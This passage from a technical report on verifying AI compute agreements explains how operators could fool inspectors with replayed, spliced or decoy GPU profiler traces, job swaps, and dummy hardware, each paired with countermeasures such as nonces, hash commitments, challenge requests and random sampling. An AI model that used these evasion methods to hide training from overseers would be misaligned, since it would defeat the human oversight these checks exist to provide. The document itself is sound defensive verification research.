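The operator can limit how many people see the false names by using them only in the version of the program that runs during inspections. An inspector who obtains both this version and the usual one can compare their compiled kernels. If `cache_copy` in the inspection version contains the same instructions as `adam_update` in the usual one, the operator has no innocent reason for renaming the kernel just before an inspection.

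## Replaying recorded serving traces

Relabeled training keeps the durations and launch sizes of training. An operator who has served a model before can avoid this by presenting a recording of that serving instead. The recording came from real GPUs, so its small irregularities are genuine, and it contains no backward passes to explain. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. To catch this, the inspector has to find out when the GPUs did the recorded work.

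The replay that takes the least effort is to put new dates on an old trace. This doesn't use the GPUs, so they can spend the whole time training. An operator can also re-run a recorded sequence of operations on real GPUs with made-up numbers as inputs, which produces genuine records of meaningless work. Or they can send recorded user requests to a real model, which then generates answers that no user is waiting for. The estimates of effort below are rough.

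| Measure | Redated trace | Re-run operations | Re-sent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering effort | Hours or days | Weeks, with public tools | Days, with public tools |
| GPUs occupied | None | Every GPU in the trace | Every GPU in the trace |
| Lost training throughput | Close to zero | 100% on those GPUs | 100% on those GPUs |
| People who must know | One or two, and whoever keeps records that conflict with the trace | Those who set up the run | Those who set up the run |
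| Property broken | Accuracy, and authenticity if the operator edits the dates | None | None |

Re-running operations or re-sending requests breaks none of the three properties, because the GPUs really did what the trace describes. Only the operator's declaration that customers were using the service is false. This work keeps the GPUs busy, so it can only help hide training on other chips. The operator could also use it to make new recordings, for example by running it on one server for an hour and then handing over redated copies of the trace for many servers over many weeks.

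### Re-running recorded operations

Researchers at Cornell, Meta and MIT built Mystique in 2023 to turn Meta's production jobs into benchmarks. The method of Liang and colleagues has four steps:

1. Record one iteration of the job as a PyTorch execution trace, along with a profiler trace that shows which stream each kernel used.
2. Remove duplicates. PyTorch lists both a large operation and the smaller ones inside it, and Mystique keeps only the large one.
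3. Prepare the inputs. If an earlier operation produced an input, Mystique passes that result along. Otherwise it creates an array of the right size and fills it with random values.
4. Run the operations in their original order and streams, and exchange the same amounts of data between GPUs.

Random values are good enough because most operations take the same time whatever values they process. Liang and colleagues found a few exceptions, such as looking up rows in a large table, where the input values determine which parts of memory the GPU reads.

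| Job | Original iteration | Re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers (benchmark) | 14.9 ms | 14.1 ms | −5.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 64.4 ms | 70.7 ms | +9.8% |
| Speech recognition | 316.3 ms | 229.1 ms | −27.6% |
| Recommendation model | 65.9 ms | 58.4 ms | −11.4% |
| Recommendation model on 64 GPUs | 102.5 ms | 113.1 ms | +10.3% |

Liang and colleagues report errors of only 2.5–9.8% for the four single-GPU jobs because they exclude the time taken by operations that Mystique could not run. This is fair for a benchmark, but an inspector would see the whole trace, and more than a quarter of the speech job's time would be missing. On 64 GPUs, the re-run also drew 10.2% less power than the original.

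These were all training jobs, and one iteration was enough because training repeats nearly the same step. In serving, the batch changes whenever a request arrives or finishes, so a convincing re-run needs a much longer recording.

In early 2023, Meta started Chakra, a standard format for such recordings, which the benchmarking consortium MLCommons later adopted. Sridharan, Badea and colleagues describe a replay tool in *MLCommons Chakra* (2026). The tool still uses random inputs where it can, runs all or part of a recording, and reports each kernel's timing. The researchers have published a library of training traces and are extending the recording tools to vLLM, a widely used serving engine.

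Replaying only part of a workload leaves timing clues that the trace is a replay. When Sridharan and colleagues replayed only the communication of a 43-billion-parameter model on 32 H100s, nine of the ten largest transfers ran faster than in the original run, by up to 29%, because no computation was competing with them for memory.

Random inputs would also spread the work differently from real text in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network based on its content. Chakra can record how many tokens went to each part, so a careful forger could reproduce the split. But the computed results would still be meaningless, as they are on Phantora.

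### Sending recorded requests to a real model

Replaying requests does produce usable text. The tool described in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* sends the recorded input tokens to a serving engine and makes the engine ignore the marker that normally ends an answer, so every answer has its recorded length.

In *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a replay follows the original. They recorded AI agents, which call a model and tools many times to complete one task. In at least 95% of the replayed sessions, the total input was no more than 1.18 times the recorded amount. When they ran the agents again from scratch, the corresponding figure reached 4.98.

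Gretz and colleagues replayed one session from each of two benchmarks 50 times, keeping the requests the same. The standard deviation of the time per output token was 5.2% of the mean for one session and 10.7% for the other. Two traces of the same requests should therefore differ, and an operator who presents two traces with identical timings has copied a file.

A forger without customers can get requests from public datasets. Gretz and colleagues released the full text of 10,056 sessions, which contain 241,674 model calls. Other public collections, such as WEKA and Mooncake, give request sizes but not the text. Gretz and colleagues also contributed a generator to the open-source testing tool Inference Perf. The generator invents agent sessions from a few settings.

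Borrowed traffic may not resemble the declared service's traffic. Gretz and colleagues compared several collections against about 2.2 million requests to a deployed model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For input lengths, the distance was 0.223 for WEKA and 0.135–0.161 for four sets of sessions recorded on the same model. Inspectors could compare the operator's current traffic with last month's in the same way.

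The openings of the requests also affect how much prefill a trace shows. In one set of agent sessions, each began with the same 17,000 tokens of tool definitions, which a serving system can process once and reuse. Reuse saves about 0.68 seconds of GPU time per session for the 8-billion-parameter model. WEKA sessions have no common opening, so a trace of them would show far more prefill than the declared service needs.

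An inspector can search the operator's prompts for text from public collections, but rewording that text would defeat a simple search. An operator with real customers can reuse their old requests instead. The answers would pass a check like the one in *DiFR*, because the declared model produced them. The inspector would need the customers' own logs to discover that nobody sent those requests on the day in question.

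### Signs of an old recording

Redating a trace shifts all its timestamps by the same amount and leaves the durations unchanged, so if the operator uses a recording twice, the inspector can find the same durations in the same order. The durations of two genuine runs of the 412.6-microsecond kernel match to the nanosecond about once in 15,000 times, so ten matches in a row would occur by chance less than once in 10⁴¹ times. Even if the clock ticked only once per microsecond, the chance of ten matches in a row would be about one in 450 billion.

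The inspector should keep every trace, or at least its sequence of durations, and compare new traces with those from all GPUs at the site. This catches an operator who submits copies of one server's recording as the traces of a hundred servers. It fails if the operator uses each recording only once or adds noise. To avoid repeats without adding noise, the operator needs one GPU-hour of recorded serving for every GPU-hour of false trace. A company that has served a model for years has plenty, provided that it kept the traces, which take up 0.58 terabytes per GPU per day at 67,000 records per second, assuming 100 bytes per record.

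An inspector can estimate the difference between two servers' clocks from a trace and compare it with a direct measurement made during the inspection. A replayed trace contains the difference from when it was recorded, which may not match. A forger who anticipates this check can shift each server's timestamps separately to reproduce the current difference.

The contents of a trace have to match the software in use on its supposed date. For example, a recording from before CUDA 13.1 can't contain context switches. Library updates also change kernels' names and register counts. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) built a shared pool of training and serving traces, each with a card listing details such as the driver version, chips, network and software framework. An inspector could require a similar card that also lists the GPU firmware version, and compare it with the site's maintenance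 records.

The operator can edit a card as easily as a trace. The effects of an update that the inspector chooses are harder to fake. If the inspector has the operator install a particular library version, kernels in older recordings may have the wrong names, durations or register counts, and the operator would then have to make new recordings. That may take only an hour on one server, so the update limits how old a recording can be but does not show that a trace is current.

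### Testing that a trace is fresh

A freshness test uses a value the operator could not have known in advance. Suppose the inspector sends a nonce, a random number used once, at 14:00. The operator adds it to the trace and returns a hash of both at 14:05. The operator must have computed the hash in those five minutes, but the trace could be a year old, because the operator can add a new nonce to an old trace.

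The nonce is useful only if it affects the GPU's work or enters the record somewhere the operator cannot reach. The protected path that Rahman and Tajdari call for would therefore bind a nonce into the signed readings so that the operator cannot replay old readings.

A hash that the inspector has already received is a commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The operator could send one hash per GPU at the end of each minute. For 1,000 GPUs, 32-byte hashes would amount to 46 megabytes a day. The inspector would later choose some of those minutes at random, and the operator would have to produce traces that match the hashes.

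If a fraction *f* of the minutes are false and the inspector opens *k* of them, the chance of opening at least one false minute is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 5% of the trace minutes are false and the inspector opens 60 at random, the chance of opening at least one false minute is about 95%. The inspector still has to recognize it by comparing it with customers' logs or other evidence, because a good replay may look perfect on its own.

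The inspector can also send the declared service a new prompt, called a challenge request, while the profiler is running. The trace must then show the GPUs processing that prompt.

In the toy example, a matrix multiplication divides its output into tiles 128 tokens high, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens gives a grid of 64 × 32 blocks and one of 1,280 tokens gives 10 × 32. The inspector can choose among 64 lengths, from 128 to 8,192 tokens in steps of 128, and read each one from the grid. If the inspector sends ten prompts and picks each length at random, the number of possible sequences is

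64¹⁰ = 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

An old recording of ten requests would have about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of matching. Even if the operator could search a billion starting points in old recordings, the chance of finding a match would be about one in a billion.

Real serving systems make the lengths harder to read because they may split a long prompt into pieces, process several prompts together, or skip text they have seen before. The inspector should begin each prompt with new random text and may need to know how the system forms its batches. Even if the inspector could distinguish only 16 groups of lengths, a chance match would happen only about once in 10¹² times.

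The test costs little. The prompts average 4,160 tokens, so the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.7 seconds of GPU time to prefill all ten.

### Splicing live answers into an old trace

The operator can run the ten challenges on a spare GPU, answer them correctly, and insert the new records into an old trace of a GPU that is really training. They could also build the inserted part from 64 recordings, one for each prompt length, and use the spare GPU only for the answers. The one in 10¹⁸ chance of a match therefore applies only to unedited recordings.

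A splice breaks authenticity, and the operator has to make the edited trace agree with what the inspector saw:

- **Times.** The inspector knows when each prompt left and when each token of the answer came back. The prefill has to fit between those times, and a decode step has to end shortly before each token arrives.
- **The other requests.** A prompt of 8,192 tokens takes about 0.33 seconds to prefill. If the GPU was producing tokens for 64 other requests at 200 steps per second, it would miss about 66 steps. At 320 kernels per step, the operator has to remove or delay some 21,000 records.
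- **The batch.** While the model answers the challenge, each decode step handles 65 requests, not 64. A 200-token answer therefore affects about 64,000 records, which may need different grids or durations.
- **The chip.** If the spare GPU is faster or slower than the one in the old trace, the speed changes at the splice. The operator also has to renumber the correlation IDs.

Software could make all these changes, particularly with the help of a trace simulator. The inspector can make this harder by demanding a hash of each minute's trace within seconds, since the operator then has to answer the challenges and finish the edits almost immediately.

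Challenges should also be hard to distinguish from customers' requests. If they come from a known address, the operator can send them all to a server that really runs the declared service. Sending them through ordinary accounts forces the operator to treat every request as a possible challenge, unless the declared service has no outside customers, in which case any request from outside is a challenge.

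The timing of the challenges matters even more than their volume. If the inspector challenges each of 1,000 GPUs with ten prompts once an hour, at a different time for each GPU, the prefill takes about 1,660 GPU-seconds per hour, which is less than half of one spare GPU's capacity. If the inspector instead challenges all 1,000 at once and requires the answers to begin within five seconds, the operator needs about 330 GPUs for the prefill alone.

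The inspected party could still pause training for the five seconds that the simultaneous challenges last. If the served model is already in memory, the pause takes up only 0.14% of an hour. The challenges therefore show only that the GPUs could serve at that moment, and the inspector has to repeat them at unpredictable times to learn anything about the rest of the hour.

### Stuxnet and physical watermarking

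Industrial saboteurs have already used replay in Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that an early version took over controllers that each managed the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges, and cut the plant's own control program off from the real signals. According to a summary of Langner's findings on the news site MacSurfer, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it stressed the centrifuges.

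Stuxnet's code sat between the sensors and the people watching them, much as the host's software sits between the GPU and an inspector. It replayed the same 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings about 171 times an hour, so the loop was easy to detect for anyone who looked. A longer recording would have avoided that weakness.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a more general defense in 2009. Sinopoli's *TRUST Security Seminar* describes an attacker who records sensor readings while a system is in a steady state and replays them during an attack. The defenders use a model of the system to predict each reading from earlier readings and commands, and raise an alarm if the predictions are too far off. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) sets out the conditions under which a replay can succeed. Roughly, it works if the predictions soon adjust to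 the recorded readings. The recording then fits the predictions as well as real readings would, so the alarm goes off no more often than usual.

Physical watermarking adds a small random change *d* to each command. Consider the simplest case, in which a command affects only the next reading, by *b* times its size. Let *P* be the normal variance of the prediction error *r*, and *q* the variance of *d*. The defenders know *d* and include it in their predictions, so in honest operation the average of *r*² ÷ *P* remains 1. A recording contains the effect of an old random change and lacks the effect of the new one. Both add to the error, and the average rises to

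1 + 2*b*²*q* ÷ *P*.

If *b*²*q* is half of *P*, the average doubles. Over 50 readings with normally distributed errors, the sum of *r*² ÷ *P* would be about 50 ± 10 in honest operation and 100 ± 20 during a replay, so an alarm threshold of 75 would catch most replays. A larger watermark reveals a replay sooner but disturbs the plant more. Mo and colleagues therefore choose the watermark that gives the best detection for a given loss in control performance.

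Challenge requests work in the same way. Their random prompt lengths serve as the watermark, and they take up a little serving capacity. The mathematics applies less well, because it assumes a linear system with a known model, and a serving cluster is not linear. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the need for a known model by estimating the system's parameters while it runs, but still assumes that the system is linear and does not change over time.

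The attacker's knowledge is a greater difficulty. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) shows that passive monitoring can fail against attackers who know the system's model and have access to some of its inputs and outputs, and recommends active tests for this reason. A watermark is such a test, but it works best if the attacker cannot see it. Plant engineers can hide a watermark from someone who controls only the sensors, but when the watermark is an inspector's prompt, the operator's machines have to answer it, so the operator can see it and use it to work out what the trace should show.

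## Profiling a decoy job while training runs elsewhere

An operator with enough GPUs can serve a permitted model on some machines, profile only those, and train on the rest, without having to splice answers into an old trace. The permitted work is then a decoy job. Its trace is authentic and accurate but incomplete, because it omits the machines used for training.

A decoy passes the checks that catch other forgeries because the profiled job really ran. Its durations vary naturally, its hashes match, and it answers challenge requests correctly. Even a signature made inside the GPU would be valid. An operator with paying customers can use the service they already run as the decoy, so it also brings in revenue while hiding the training.

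To detect a decoy, the inspector has to know how much chip-time the site has and how much of it the traces cover.

### Where the training can run

The operator profiles one server and trains on another. The training leaves no sign in the trace, but the other server draws power, gives off heat, exchanges gradients with other servers and writes checkpoints. At the H100's rated maximum of 700 watts, 2,000 hidden GPUs would draw up to 1.4 megawatts, not counting the rest of their servers. A correct list of the site's hardware would also include these GPUs, so the operator has to leave them off the list or explain why they have no traces.

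The operator can run the decoy job and the training on the same chips at different times. If the inspector asks for ten minutes of tracing per hour, the operator can serve during those ten minutes and train for the other fifty. A service with fewer users at night offers a more natural opportunity. If 4,000 of a site's 10,000 GPUs train for 12 hours every night, they provide 48,000 chip-hours a day, the same as 2,000 GPUs training around the clock. The operator can still give the inspector a true serving trace of every GPU from the afternoon. The signs are the untraced hours, the checkpoints that the operator writes before switching, and a customer-facing service that runs on fewer machines than the operator declares for those hours.

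The inspected party can train on the same GPU that runs the decoy serving job, at the same time, because CUPTI traces one process and the profiler would record only the serving. However, the two processes compete for the chip. In the 8-billion-parameter example, a decode step takes about 5 ms, so a GPU can complete about 200 per second. If training takes half of the GPU's time, the serving process completes about 100 per second, and its trace shows long kernels or gaps of several milliseconds. Measuring activity across the whole GPU would show that the chip was busy during those gaps, and a small test program that times itself on the chip might also slow down.

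Memory is a tighter limit. The served model's weights take 16 GB. The training job needs another 16 GB for weights and 28 GB for gradients and optimizer data, which leaves 20 GB of an H100's 80 GB. At 0.52 MB per token, 20 GB holds the key-value cache for about 38,000 tokens, or 600 for each of 64 requests, even if training needed no working memory. A model that stores a quarter as much per token could fit 2,400 per request. If the operator's customers regularly send documents of 10,000 tokens, the GPU can't hold both jobs.

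The estimates of effort below are rough.

| Measure | Other chips | Same chips, other times | Same chips, same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering effort | Hours to choose what to profile; weeks or more to explain the other chips | Days or weeks to automate the switching | Weeks to make the two jobs fit |
| Extra chips | Those that run the decoy, unless it serves real customers | None | None |
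| Lost training throughput | Close to zero | The time spent serving and switching | The decoy's share of each chip |
| People who must know | Whoever assigns the jobs and keeps the hardware list | Whoever runs the scheduler, and probably the staff on call | The developers, and whoever monitors the GPUs |

### Drawing samples at random

An inspector who draws GPUs and minutes at random can reuse the formula for opening hashed trace minutes. If *f* is now the hidden fraction of the site's chip-time, the chance that at least one of *k* unannounced samples falls on hidden work is

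1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With *f* = 20% and *k* = 20 samples, the chance of detection is 98.8%. Reaching a detection chance of *p* takes ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*) samples, rounded up.

| Hidden share of chip-time | Samples for 95% | Samples for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A large company can hide the same training run more easily than a small one, but only because the hidden share of its GPUs, *f*, is smaller. If 2,000 hidden GPUs sit among 100,000 instead of 10,000, *f* falls to 2%, and 20 samples have only a 33% chance of finding one. The inspector would need 149 samples for a 95% chance.

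The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, which depends on how the inspector makes them. Suppose the inspector visits once and examines 20 GPUs at the same moment. If 2,000 of the 10,000 GPUs train all day, the chance of finding one is still 98.8%. If all 10,000 train together for 20% of the time, the 20 GPUs are either all training or all serving, and the chance falls to 20%. Watching one server at 20 different moments would probably catch training that all the GPUs do together, but if a fixed fifth of the servers did the training, it would miss it four times out of five. The draws therefore have to vary both the GPU and the time.

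A sample is also useful only if the inspector recognizes training in it. If the inspector recognizes a fraction *d* of the samples that contain hidden training, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ᵏ. With *d* = 50%, that chance falls from 98.8% to 87.8%. If the operator can give the inspector a forged trace of the chosen GPU and no other evidence exists, *d* may be close to zero. The table's figures are therefore upper limits for an inspector who relies on traces alone.

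False alarms also accumulate across samples. With the 3.06% false alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, an inspection that takes 20 independent samples from an honest site would have a 46% chance of at least one alarm, so a single alarm is only a reason to look at that GPU again.

### When the operator influences the sample

If the operator chooses which *k* GPUs to profile, the chance of detection is zero as long as at least *k* GPUs are doing permitted work. A thousand traces from GPUs the operator chose are therefore weaker evidence than 20 from GPUs the inspector chose at random.

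Letting the operator refuse GPUs can be almost as damaging. Suppose the inspector draws 20 of the 10,000 GPUs, and four are among the 2,000 hidden ones. The operator says those four are down for maintenance and offers others. If the inspector accepts, the hidden GPUs never enter the sample. The refusals are still evidence, because if 2% of an honest site's GPUs are out of service at any time, four or more refusals in 20 draws would happen in only about one inspection in 1,700. The inspector should record every refusal, examine the GPU anyway, and never accept the operator's substitute.

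Warning has a similar effect. If the operator can switch a GPU from training to serving before the trace begins, the inspector finds serving wherever they look. Let *w* be the fraction of switches that succeed in time. The chance of detection is then

1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *w*))ᵏ.

With *f* = 20% and *k* = 20, the probability of detection falls from 98.8% when no switch to the decoy succeeds to 18.2% when 95% do, and to zero when all do. More samples help only if switches sometimes fail. If a well-tested switch never fails, no number of samples will expose the operator. With a 5% failure rate, 20 samples a day for 30 days would expose the operator with 99.8% probability, if failures are independent.

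### How long a swap takes

How short the notice period must be depends on how fast the operator can swap the jobs. To swap them, the operator has to stop the training, save its state, and start the served model. Tools such as CRIUgpu, PhoenixOS and Microsoft's Singularity can save a running GPU job and restore it later, so the operator may not have to develop their own.

The amount of data to be moved sets a lower limit on the time. In the 8-billion-parameter example, eight GPUs share a training state of 96 GB, or 12 GB each, and each GPU must then load 16 GB of served weights. The table uses assumed transfer rates of 50 GB/s between each GPU and the host's memory, 10 GB/s for the server's disks, and 2 GB/s per server for the site's shared storage.

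| Where the operator saves the training state | Saving | Loading the served model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | 0.24 s | 0.32 s | 0.6 s |
| The server's own disks | 9.6 s | 1.6 s | 11 s |
| Shared storage | 48 s | 8 s | 56 s |
| Nowhere; the operator returns to the last checkpoint | None | 0.32 s | 0.3 s, plus 33 minutes of lost training on average |

These times are calculated, not measured. A real swap must also finish or abandon the current training step, which takes up to four seconds, and starting a serving program from scratch can add a minute or more. An operator can avoid most of the startup delay by keeping the program loaded and paused. A larger model does not necessarily take longer to swap, because its state is spread over more GPUs. Copying the full memory of an 80 GB GPU to host memory would take 1.6 seconds at the same speed.

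At these speeds, almost any ordinary notice gives the operator time to swap in a decoy. A day's warning is enough for thousands of swaps. An unannounced visit is little better, since the inspector has to pass the gate, show identification and walk to the right rack. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected party accompany inspectors continuously, so the operator would know where the inspector was heading. If reaching the rack takes 15 minutes, the operator has about 16 times as long as the slowest swap in the table needs. A remote request that requires a trace to begin within five seconds would prevent a swap through disks or shared storage, but not one through host memory.

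Swapping only when the inspector asks also sacrifices very little training time. Removing one GPU stalls the whole training job unless the operator has a spare. Of 20 samples a day, about four would fall on the hidden 20%. If each pauses the job for ten minutes, the operator loses 40 minutes a day, or 2.8% of its training time.

The inspector can look for signs of a swap. A trace that begins too soon after the server starts will include the copying of 16 GB of weights to the GPU. A newly started server also has none of its customers' earlier text in memory, so it must reprocess long conversations from the beginning. One recent start is unremarkable, but if the sampled servers have usually started within the last few minutes and the rest of the site has not, somebody is probably preparing them for inspection.

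The better defense against swapping is to sample past minutes, using the same minute-by-minute hashes that help against replay. On Friday, the inspector can ask what GPU 7,341 did at 03:12 on Tuesday, and by then it is too late to swap anything. To hide 2,000 GPUs, the operator needs a false trace for every minute on each one, or 2.88 million GPU-minutes a day. The decoy alone is then not enough, so the operator also has to replay or generate traces.

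Baker and colleagues give a related rule for physical measurements. The measurements can be periodic if they are too frequent for the operator to practically reduce activity before each one, or random if there are enough of them to keep the error small.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can use sampling to check whether some of the work was hidden, and compute accounting to check whether enough unexplained capacity remains for a violation. A site with 10,000 GPUs has 240,000 chip-hours a day, from which the inspector subtracts the hours used by verified jobs. Scher and Thiergart say that, for most ways of classifying work, showing that the remainder is too small for a violation takes a non-trivial argument.

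The remainder an inspector can leave unexplained depends on the agreement's limit and the length of the period. Suppose the agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. At 400 teraFLOP/s, one GPU performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, so a violation takes about 694,000 chip-hours. The site provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and an unexplained 5% is 360,000, too few for a violation. After two months, the same 5% is 720,000, which is enough. Over a year, the inspector could leave only 0.8% unexplained. An inspector therefore has to add up the remainders from month to month.

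Two thousand hidden GPUs would pass the limit in about two weeks. In about ten days, they could train the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

**Estimating what a job should use.** The total is easy to calculate if the inspector knows the number of chips. The hard part is deciding how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed, because an operator can exaggerate. Baker and colleagues describe three methods. The first assumes that the operator ran the jobs efficiently:

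chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes to the operations the model requires. Baker and colleagues put the range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the program. A small error in this number can hide a great deal. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 GPUs process the declared jobs at 50% utilization, using 192,000 chip-hours a day, while the other 2,000 train. If the inspector assumes a utilization of 40%, the formula gives

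192,000 × 50 ÷ 40 = 240,000 chip-hours,

and the hidden GPUs disappear from the account. If the inspector assumes 50%, an honest operator who used all 10,000 GPUs at 40% will seem to be hiding 20% of the site. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate based on what is achievable in practice. They suggest that the inspector could also help honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

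The second method uses outside measurements, such as power draw, to estimate how many operations the hardware performed, and compares that number with how many the declared jobs required. The hardware may legitimately perform more. For example, a training program that repeats the forward pass to save memory adds 2*PT* operations to the usual 6*PT*, an increase of a third. For inference the two numbers are normally equal, so a large excess in a declared inference job needs an explanation.

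In the third method, the inspector credits only chip-hours whose physical measurements match a verified job. Baker and colleagues note that an operator might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern of measurements.

Traces can help with the first method because they show how fast a declared job runs on real hardware. But a decoy can mislead the inspector even if every record in its trace is true. In the serving example, a GPU produces 12,800 tokens per second when it handles 64 requests at once. Decoding spends most of its time reading weights, so a step with 51 requests takes nearly as long as one with 64. If the operator gives the profiled GPUs only 51 requests each, their traces make it look as if the service needs about 10,000 GPUs, when 8,000 could do the work at 64 requests each. The total number of tokens is the same either way, so the customers' bills match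 the operator's account.

Smaller batches can give users faster answers, so an operator may have an honest reason to use them. The inspector should therefore ask why the operator chose the batch size and test the service at a larger one on trusted hardware. If the answers are still fast enough for customers, the inspector can calculate the chip-hours using the larger, more efficient batch size.

Baker and colleagues list several other ways to inflate a declaration. An operator can claim to have run the same job more often than they did, submit code containing calculations they never performed, or declare inference whose outputs they can predict with less computation. Searching for duplicates addresses the first trick, and requiring the model's intermediate results addresses the last. Baker and colleagues consider the second the hardest to counter.

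An operator whose servers have different kinds of hardware can also hide work by misreporting which server ran which job. In Baker and colleagues' example, one server can perform 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second can perform 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs each job on the server that suits it and completes 200 units of each, but declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. That declaration accounts for the full capacity of both machines while hiding half of the work. The inspector can prevent this by crediting only an efficient assignment of jobs to servers.

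### Explaining 2,000 missing GPUs

Suppose the inspector has an accurate count of 10,000 GPUs, and genuine traces cover 8,000 of them. The operator has to account for the other 2,000, which amount to 48,000 GPU-hours a day.

- **Idle.** The operator can say that nobody needed them. At $30,000 each, the price for an H100 that Baker and colleagues cite, they cost $60 million, so the inspector should ask why the operator bought them. Idle GPUs also draw far less power than busy ones.
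- **Broken.** A fifth of the site out of order at once would be remarkable. Broken GPUs should have repair records, and the inspector can try to run them.
- **Serving.** The operator can cover the 2,000 with copied traces from the other 8,000. Copies contain repeated durations, and they also imply 25.6 million extra tokens per second, or about 2.2 trillion a day, that no customer received.
- **Inefficient.** The operator can spread the real tokens over all 10,000 GPUs on paper, with 51 requests on each. This avoids the extra tokens, but the 2,000 still need traces, and those traces have to show the smaller batches.

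A sensible operator would use a little of each. They might report 300 GPUs as broken and 700 as idle, and spread the service over the remaining 9,000 with 57 requests on each instead of 64. A 3% failure rate, 7% idle capacity and slightly small batches would each look ordinary. The inspector should therefore set a single limit for all the excuses together, including the chip-hours lost to apparent inefficiency, because the operator could use up every one of several separate limits.

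With this combination, the decoy's traces are still true, but the operator also needs false maintenance records, false idle reports and fabricated or replayed traces for 1,000 GPUs. The scheme then has all the weaknesses of those forgeries and requires more people to take part.

An unexplained gap does not prove a violation, because honest operators also keep poor records. Baker and colleagues describe responses that escalate from a request for clarification to focused investigations, then more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

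The inspector can also make unexplained GPUs less useful. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 GPUs fast connections to each other but only slow ones to the outside. A group that serves 12,800 tokens per second on each GPU sends out about 6.6 MB per second, at four bytes per token. At that speed, two groups training the 8-billion-parameter model together would need about 41 minutes per step to exchange 16 GB of gradients. One group could still train alone, but it would need 163 days for the run that 2,000 GPUs finish in ten. Training methods that exchange data less often would make this limit less effective, and Scher and Thiergart name advances in distributed training as a core difficulty for verification.

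### Knowing how many chips there are

Random sampling and compute accounting both fail if the inspector starts with the wrong number of chips. An operator who has 10,000 GPUs but declares 8,000 can provide a true trace for every declared chip-hour. Samples drawn from the declared GPUs will never include a hidden one, and the accounts will balance.

Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to begin by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to ensure that declared chips stay there. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a covert site may be hard to find. Monitoring may also need to include fairly small sites. They warn that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips could jointly carry out one large training run.

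Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. By the same formula, if 20% of the chips on a sales list are missing, asking to see 20 at random has a 98.8% chance of finding at least one missing. They also mention that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors compare a facility's design with the building during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. In a data center, a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster a few meters from the declared one.

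An operator could also split a violation between known and secret sites and stay below the limit at each. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's threshold at half the overall limit to prevent this.

### Dummy servers in an export case

A count of equipment can include machines that don't work. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers with restricted NVIDIA GPUs to China. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for its own use. Many had allegedly already gone to China when the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see them. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas, and photographs show some of them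 in a rented warehouse at the time of an audit in August 2025.

Prosecutors allege that the group later reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.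 The account of the dummies comes from the indictment and remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

The case concerned exports, and nobody forged a profiler trace, but an operator could use the same method to falsify an account of 10,000 GPUs. The operator could move 2,000 real GPUs to a secret site, leave replicas in the racks, and report the replicas as idle or broken. The count would still come to 10,000, and nobody would expect traces from those machines. Serial numbers would not expose the replicas if someone had moved the labels from the real GPUs onto them.

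A replica cannot calculate anything, however. The inspector should pick some of the supposedly idle GPUs at random, have them switched on, and give each a fresh calculation that only a working chip of that type could finish in time. The inspector should also watch the cables, because a replica could pass along an answer from a real GPU elsewhere. For GPUs that the operator calls broken, the inspector can seal a random sample and send it to a laboratory both sides trust, which can open the chips and check whether they are genuine.

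## Attested profiling on the operator's machines

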